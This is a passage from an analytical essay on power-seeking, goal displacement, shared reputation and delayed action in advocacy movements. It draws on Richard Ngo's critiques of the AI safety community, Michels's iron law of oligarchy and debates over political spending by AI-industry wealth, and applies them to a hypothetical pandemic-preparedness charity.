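Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who then worked at OpenAI, named this problem in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024). He calls a group "structurally power-seeking" if it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power, whatever its motives.

1. The AI safety community is structurally power-seeking, more so than most advocacy groups. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, recruits students, and favours people who share its concerns for jobs and grants. Ngo thinks this is because its members judge actions by their consequences, feel that time is short, and concentrate on elites.
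2. The world defends itself against groups that gather power, whatever their motives. Outsiders can't easily check motives, and people who want power often have good arguments for why they should get it. Ngo's examples of this resistance include criticism of billionaires' donations, conspiratorial journalism, and a movement that defends open-source AI.
3. The results of seeking power will become more extreme. People who took AI seriously early could gain a great deal of power as it becomes more important, but they will also face opponents who are much better at winning power struggles.

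Ngo accepted that nobody gets anything done without seeking some power. He recommended that advocates work more on legitimacy, for example by informing the public or designing checks that stop anyone from gaining too much control over AI. He also wanted advocates to care more about whether decision-makers are competent and less about whether they already worry about AI, since he expected events to worry them soon anyway. Later he added that advocates should stop thinking it is their job to ensure a good outcome, because people who think this will try to control others, provoke resistance, and then conclude that they need more control.

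Ready Wards is structurally power-seeking, since its plan for the first ten years is to become more influential. Ngo's argument implies that Ready Wards should expect resistance even if its founders are sincere.

### Replies to Ngo

One reader denied that seeking power causes the resistance. Harvard and the trading firm Jane Street recruit more elite students than effective altruist groups do, and the Gates Foundation lobbies dozens of governments, yet none seemed to meet as much hostility. The reader blamed more specific causes, including FTX's crimes, AI companies that use talk of safety as advertising, rival movements that feel ignored, and advocates' inability to show that they won't disempower anyone.

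Ngo replied that Jane Street has a narrow aim that people understand, and that Bill Gates is the subject of many conspiracy theories. But he agreed that his account needed more detail about what provokes people, and suggested a broad political agenda, opaque dealings with other powerful groups, and plans with no obvious limit. A hospital charity has none of these, but Ready Wards acquires at least the opaque dealings if its allies learn that it is discussing a treaty privately with a few friendly officials.

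Other readers argued that much of the opposition would have come anyway. Environmentalists met resistance because they wanted polluters to bear new costs, and AI safety rules also impose costs. People who want technology to advance as fast as possible would presumably oppose any rule that slowed it down. Ngo answered that safety advocates' attacks on open-source AI had helped turn a collection of anonymous accounts into an organised political force, because a movement forms more easily when it has an enemy. He had also met libertarians who joined the other side over California's SB 1047. His answer is plausible, but those libertarians were objecting to a bill, and they might have joined the other side even if a less influential group had proposed it.

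A later review of Ngo's post went further and rated it zero. The reviewer thought that American politics polarises any issue voters start to care about, and that advocates need public attention to pass laws, so they can't avoid polarisation by behaving more cooperatively. If so, Ngo's advice is much less useful for a treaty that needs public support than for one a few diplomats could settle quietly.

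Some readers objected that the label was too broad, since it would cover a woman who goes to a party hoping to find a job in housing policy. One also distinguished between seeking power and asking others to use theirs. A treaty would give powers to governments and inspectors, and hardly any to the founders of Ready Wards. Ngo replied that rules for AI would in practice let safety advocates decide which models companies may release. Similarly, the treaty's inspectors might come from groups like Ready Wards, so an ally could reasonably ask the founders whether they expect such jobs.

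Ngo had a possible conflict of interest of his own. Readers pointed out that his employer was trying to build what it called the most powerful technology yet, and would benefit if its critics lost influence. He added a note about his job. His argument could still be right, but the exchange shows how quickly people in a movement start examining one another's motives when they disagree about power.

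### When the organisation becomes the goal

Sincere founders may still come to value their organisation more than its purpose, a shift sociologists call goal displacement. The classic account is *Political Parties*, which Robert Michels published in 1911 after studying socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats. A party needs full-time officials to fight elections. These officials gain skills and information that ordinary members lack, and they come to depend on the party for their income and status. They then avoid anything that might lead the state to crush the party, including the revolution it exists to bring about. Michels called this tendency towards rule by a few leaders the iron law of oligarchy.

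In August 1914 the German Social Democrats voted to fund a war they had long promised to oppose. Many people have seen this as confirmation of Michels's theory, although fear of Russia and patriotism among the party's voters could also explain it.

Later evidence suggests that this is a tendency with exceptions. In 1956 Seymour Martin Lipset and two colleagues described an American printers' union where two organised parties had competed for office for decades, so its leaders could not simply entrench themselves. In 2000 Kim Voss and Rachel Sherman found that some Californian union branches had become more radical after decades of caution, partly because of a crisis and partly because they hired staff from other movements. An organisation can also change its goal for good reasons. The American charity now called the March of Dimes was founded to fight polio and turned to birth defects after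 a vaccine succeeded in 1955. The change preserved the organisation, but it also put experienced staff and a network of volunteers to good use.

In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) later described something close to goal displacement among AI safety researchers. Ngo argues that researchers at the leading companies gradually stretched the term "alignment research", meaning work on making AI systems do what people intend, to include work that mainly made AI more capable. In 2021, for example, OpenAI staff built WebGPT, which let a language model browse the internet. Some justified it as alignment research because a model that could look things up might be more honest. According to Ngo, WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which drew many billions of dollars into the race to build more powerful AI.

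In this account, people can make self-serving choices without lying. The future could go in so many ways that a clever person can usually find one in which the work he would enjoy is also the work that helps most. Intelligence is little protection against this, because it also helps people find better excuses. One reader added that money and status change what people believe, so they sincerely come to think that a well-paid job is harmless or even useful.

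Ngo worked at OpenAI and saw some of this firsthand, but he was writing years later and with a strong view of who had gone wrong. He withdrew one criticism of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, after seeing further evidence. He also declined to say confidently that speeding up AI had been bad for the world. His account is better evidence that people can keep using a label after their work has changed than that any particular researcher betrayed the cause. Ready Wards would be doing the same if it began to describe every new hospital project as preparation for the treaty.

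### Standing that belongs to everyone

Some of the standing that Ready Wards might use also belongs to its allies. Suppose ten groups, including Ready Wards, work on pandemics and officials hardly distinguish between them. Ready Wards could launch a loud campaign for the treaty that earns it publicity worth 3 units but lowers the standing of each of the ten groups by 1 unit. Ready Wards would end up 2 units ahead, while the ten groups together would be 7 units worse off. An ally may call this selfish, even if the founders just didn't think about the other nine groups.

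Officials may group together organisations that disagree with one another. The head of Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, told Ngo that it was not part of the same power base as most effective altruists working on AI, and that the movement's largest funder would not support Lightcone. Ngo compared this to an Episcopalian assuring a Muslim neighbour that he has nothing to do with the Baptists. The differences are real, but the neighbour has little reason to care about them.

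Carrick Flynn's campaign for Congress raised the same problem. One effective altruist argued afterwards that the movement's main political advantage was that nobody had organised against it, and that anyone who ran against an effective altruist candidate would have a reason to attack the movement. Its politicians would also make it look like a faction of the Democratic Party, since only about 3% of effective altruists identified as right-wing. Both effects would hurt members who wanted to work with Republicans, even if they had opposed the campaign.

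Members then have to settle who may decide. If each of the ten groups has a 10% chance of wrongly judging that the time is right to demand a treaty, and any of them may act alone, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Giving every group a veto creates the opposite problem. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a good request, the chance that at least one blocks it is 65%. Majority voting would nearly eliminate both errors if the groups judged independently, but people who share funders and friends tend to make the same mistakes. A vote also can't bind a group that refuses to take part.

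### The moment that never comes

The calculation of whether to wait another year can give the same answer every year, so founders may delay a request forever without ever deciding to abandon it. This is more likely if they have begun to enjoy their standing. Suppose the chance of winning the treaty will never be better than it is now. Founders who want only the treaty should ask, however poor the odds, because standing they never use is worth nothing to them. But suppose they value the treaty at *G* and their standing, for its own sake, at *K*, and they would lose all of it if the request failed. They will ask only if the chance of success is above

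*K* / (*G* + *K*)

If *G* is 10, they need a 17% chance of success when *K* is 2, 50% when *K* is 10, and 75% when *K* is 30. As their reputation grows, the request becomes more likely to succeed, but they also demand better odds before making it, which looks like prudence from the outside.

Ngo gives an example from AI research. Several researchers justified training language models on human ratings of their answers as a first step. This step was profitable and improved the product. The next step, finding principled ways for people to check what a more capable AI was doing, was difficult and could wait. Ngo writes that, to a first approximation, "this next thing never came". Companies instead gave more and more of the checking to AI systems.

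People also get little credit for restraint. One reader of Ngo's post wrote that in early 2023 his research group had found some ways to make language models more capable and kept quiet about them. He thought a group that had pursued them might have grown and made its staff famous, whereas his own struggled to keep staff and raise money. He also noted that Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo praises for standing up to OpenAI, became well known partly because he had worked there. Someone who had refused to join on principle might never have been noticed. A movement that looks for trustworthy leaders among famous people will therefore mostly find people who sought influence first, which gives the next generation a reason to do the same.

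### New money from AI companies

A current dispute in American AI policy involves both shared standing and waiting. In *The Flood*, an essay written before the November 2026 elections, Leicht expects many employees of AI companies to become very rich when their companies go public. Many of them care about safety and will want to spend money on politics. But only a few organisations in Washington have the staff and reputation to use the money, and most of them have committed to the same strategy.

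Leicht's example is the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have written the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into federal law and strengthened the government's AI testing centre. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan that left out the draft's safety provisions and ended with pictures of a vigil for dead children.

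According to Leicht, the groups had bet that waiting would get them a better deal. They had also bet on an alliance with trade unions, child safety campaigners and populists, who would never trade state laws for narrow rules on the most advanced AI. Each bet is reasonable, but together they could keep the coalition waiting for a deal that all its members can accept. They also constrain people who took no part in the decision, since a politician who cares about AI safety but favours a different compromise may now expect hostile advertisements from the safety movement.

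Leicht admits that he liked the draft and that it would probably have failed anyway. The groups may also be right that a better law is coming. So the episode shows how a few organisations can use a whole movement's standing, but not that they used it badly.

Leicht proposes that donors support many independent organisations with different politics, so that a conservative candidate and a left-wing one can each hear the case for safety from someone they trust. Opponents would find it harder to campaign against a movement with no single centre. Donors would have less control, because experienced political staff may listen to them on policy but will not take their orders on tactics. Safety groups would sometimes oppose one another in Congress, which he thinks would be healthy, since nobody yet knows which policies are best.

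Leicht also expects that if safety money goes to every political camp, no camp will have a reason to lead a campaign against it. This is less convincing, because voters who are angry about data centres and jobs may dislike the AI industry's money just as much when it comes through twenty committees.

### Whether wealth should buy a hearing

Leicht anticipates the complaint that his plan is undemocratic. He replies that the money is coming anyway, so the practical question is how to limit the damage. That may be a good reason to direct the money well, but it doesn't answer the complaint. The philosopher Lechterman had already examined this complaint in *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem* (2020), when effective altruists were beginning to move from aid to political advocacy. Critics had told them to stop handing out malaria nets and instead reform the institutions that keep people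 poor. Lechterman mostly agreed with the critics about aid, but he thought advocacy would bring two problems of its own.

The first concerns measurement. The philosopher Peter Singer praised an Oxfam campaign that persuaded Ghana's government to spend oil revenue on small farmers, and estimated its return at 580% in one year. Lechterman replied that a government can reverse such a decision in its next budget, and that Oxfam could win only because it had spent decades building expertise and local partnerships. Donors who judged each campaign by its return would never have funded that work. He cites the political scientist Steven Teles, who credits the success of American conservatives partly to funders who supported organisations for many years without demanding specific results.

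This part of the argument favours the indirect route, which also requires donors to fund years of preparation. Patient funding makes it easier to build an effective group, but it also makes it easier to keep an ineffective one going, because a donor who stops asking for results can't easily tell whether Ready Wards is preparing for the treaty or has forgotten it.

The second problem Lechterman raises is unequal influence. He argues that outspending an opponent in a political debate can be wrong for the same reason as shouting one down at a town meeting, since neither money nor a loud voice makes someone right. For nearly two decades, several large American foundations used their wealth to promote market-style reforms of state schools, although surveys found that ordinary people were much less keen on these reforms than the rich were. Opponents without such funds had trouble making themselves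 heard.

This applies directly to rich employees of AI companies who spend millions on elections. It applies less to six people whose main asset is a record of accurate figures, since accuracy is a good reason to listen to someone. But their record is about hospitals, and the more they rely on it to win support on other issues, the more they resemble the loud voice at the meeting. If a minister supports the treaty because she trusts Ready Wards on beds and masks, the group's influence over arms control comes from work that has little to do with arms control.

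Lechterman suggests three partial remedies. The first is to run programmes as trials that the public can later adopt or reject, which suits hospital drills better than a treaty. The second is to help the people most affected speak for themselves. This works for poor farmers but not for people who aren't born yet. However, everyone alive today would also be at risk from an engineered pandemic and could be consulted. The third is to use private money only to counteract other powerful interests. AI safety groups can make a fair case for this, given how much AI companies spend on lobbying. Ready Wards could do so only if biotechnology companies were campaigning against a treaty.

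### Safeguards and where they fail

Permanent postponement is the easiest problem to guard against, because founders can write down in advance when they will ask. Ready Wards might commit to proposing the treaty once twenty officials have worked with it for a year, or by January 2031, whichever comes first. Without the fixed date, the founders could keep raising the required number of officials. Ngo recommends that individuals state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on and announce when those beliefs change. He prefers individual statements because nobody feels personally responsible for a group statement.

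An organisation that writes its own conditions can also change them. Many people had read Anthropic's safety policy as a promise to pause development if risks passed certain thresholds, and a 2026 revision dropped that commitment. Sometimes a change is right, since it would be foolish to keep a January 2031 deadline if a friendly foreign minister were due to take office that February. Founders who publish a deadline can still move it, but they have to explain why to people who remember the old one.

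Publishing the group's aims helps allies notice goal displacement. If the annual report lists the treaty every year but the group has spent nothing on it, a donor can ask why. But publishing the aims is weak evidence of good motives, because a careerist would be happy to publish noble ones. The founders could also satisfy the donor by holding a yearly treaty conference that changes nothing.

Choosing a first issue that is worth winning for its own sake limits the harm if everything else goes wrong. Even if the founders turn out to be vain, patients will have better hospitals and donors will not have wasted all their money. However, it makes goal displacement and postponement more likely. There will always be another good hospital project, and the founders can work on it with a clear conscience, so they have less reason to move on than if the first issue were useless.

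Separate organisations for separate issues protect shared standing. If Ready Wards kept to hospitals and another group campaigned for the treaty, a failed campaign would do less harm to the hospital work. One response to Ngo's 2026 post suggested a similar split of AI safety into intellectual, political and financial arms, with the intellectual arm in charge. But officials will link two groups that share a funder or an office. And if the separation works, the treaty group can't use the standing that Ready Wards has earned, which was the purpose of starting with hospitals.

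Outside review could address all of these problems if the reviewers can see the group's plans and publish what they find. They could check whether the founders have moved their deadline, ask allied groups about a campaign before it starts, and compare the budget with the stated aims. But it is hard to find people who know the field and don't depend on its goodwill. abrahamrowe drafted a critical post about the Flynn campaign around six months before FTX collapsed and later regretted not publishing it. Reviewers who hope for a grant from the same donors may be just as reluctant to publish criticism. Ready Wards could let an association of hospital managers and a rival pandemic group each choose a reviewer, and promise to publish their reports uncut. It would still need two people willing to spend several days a year reading the plans of a six-person charity.
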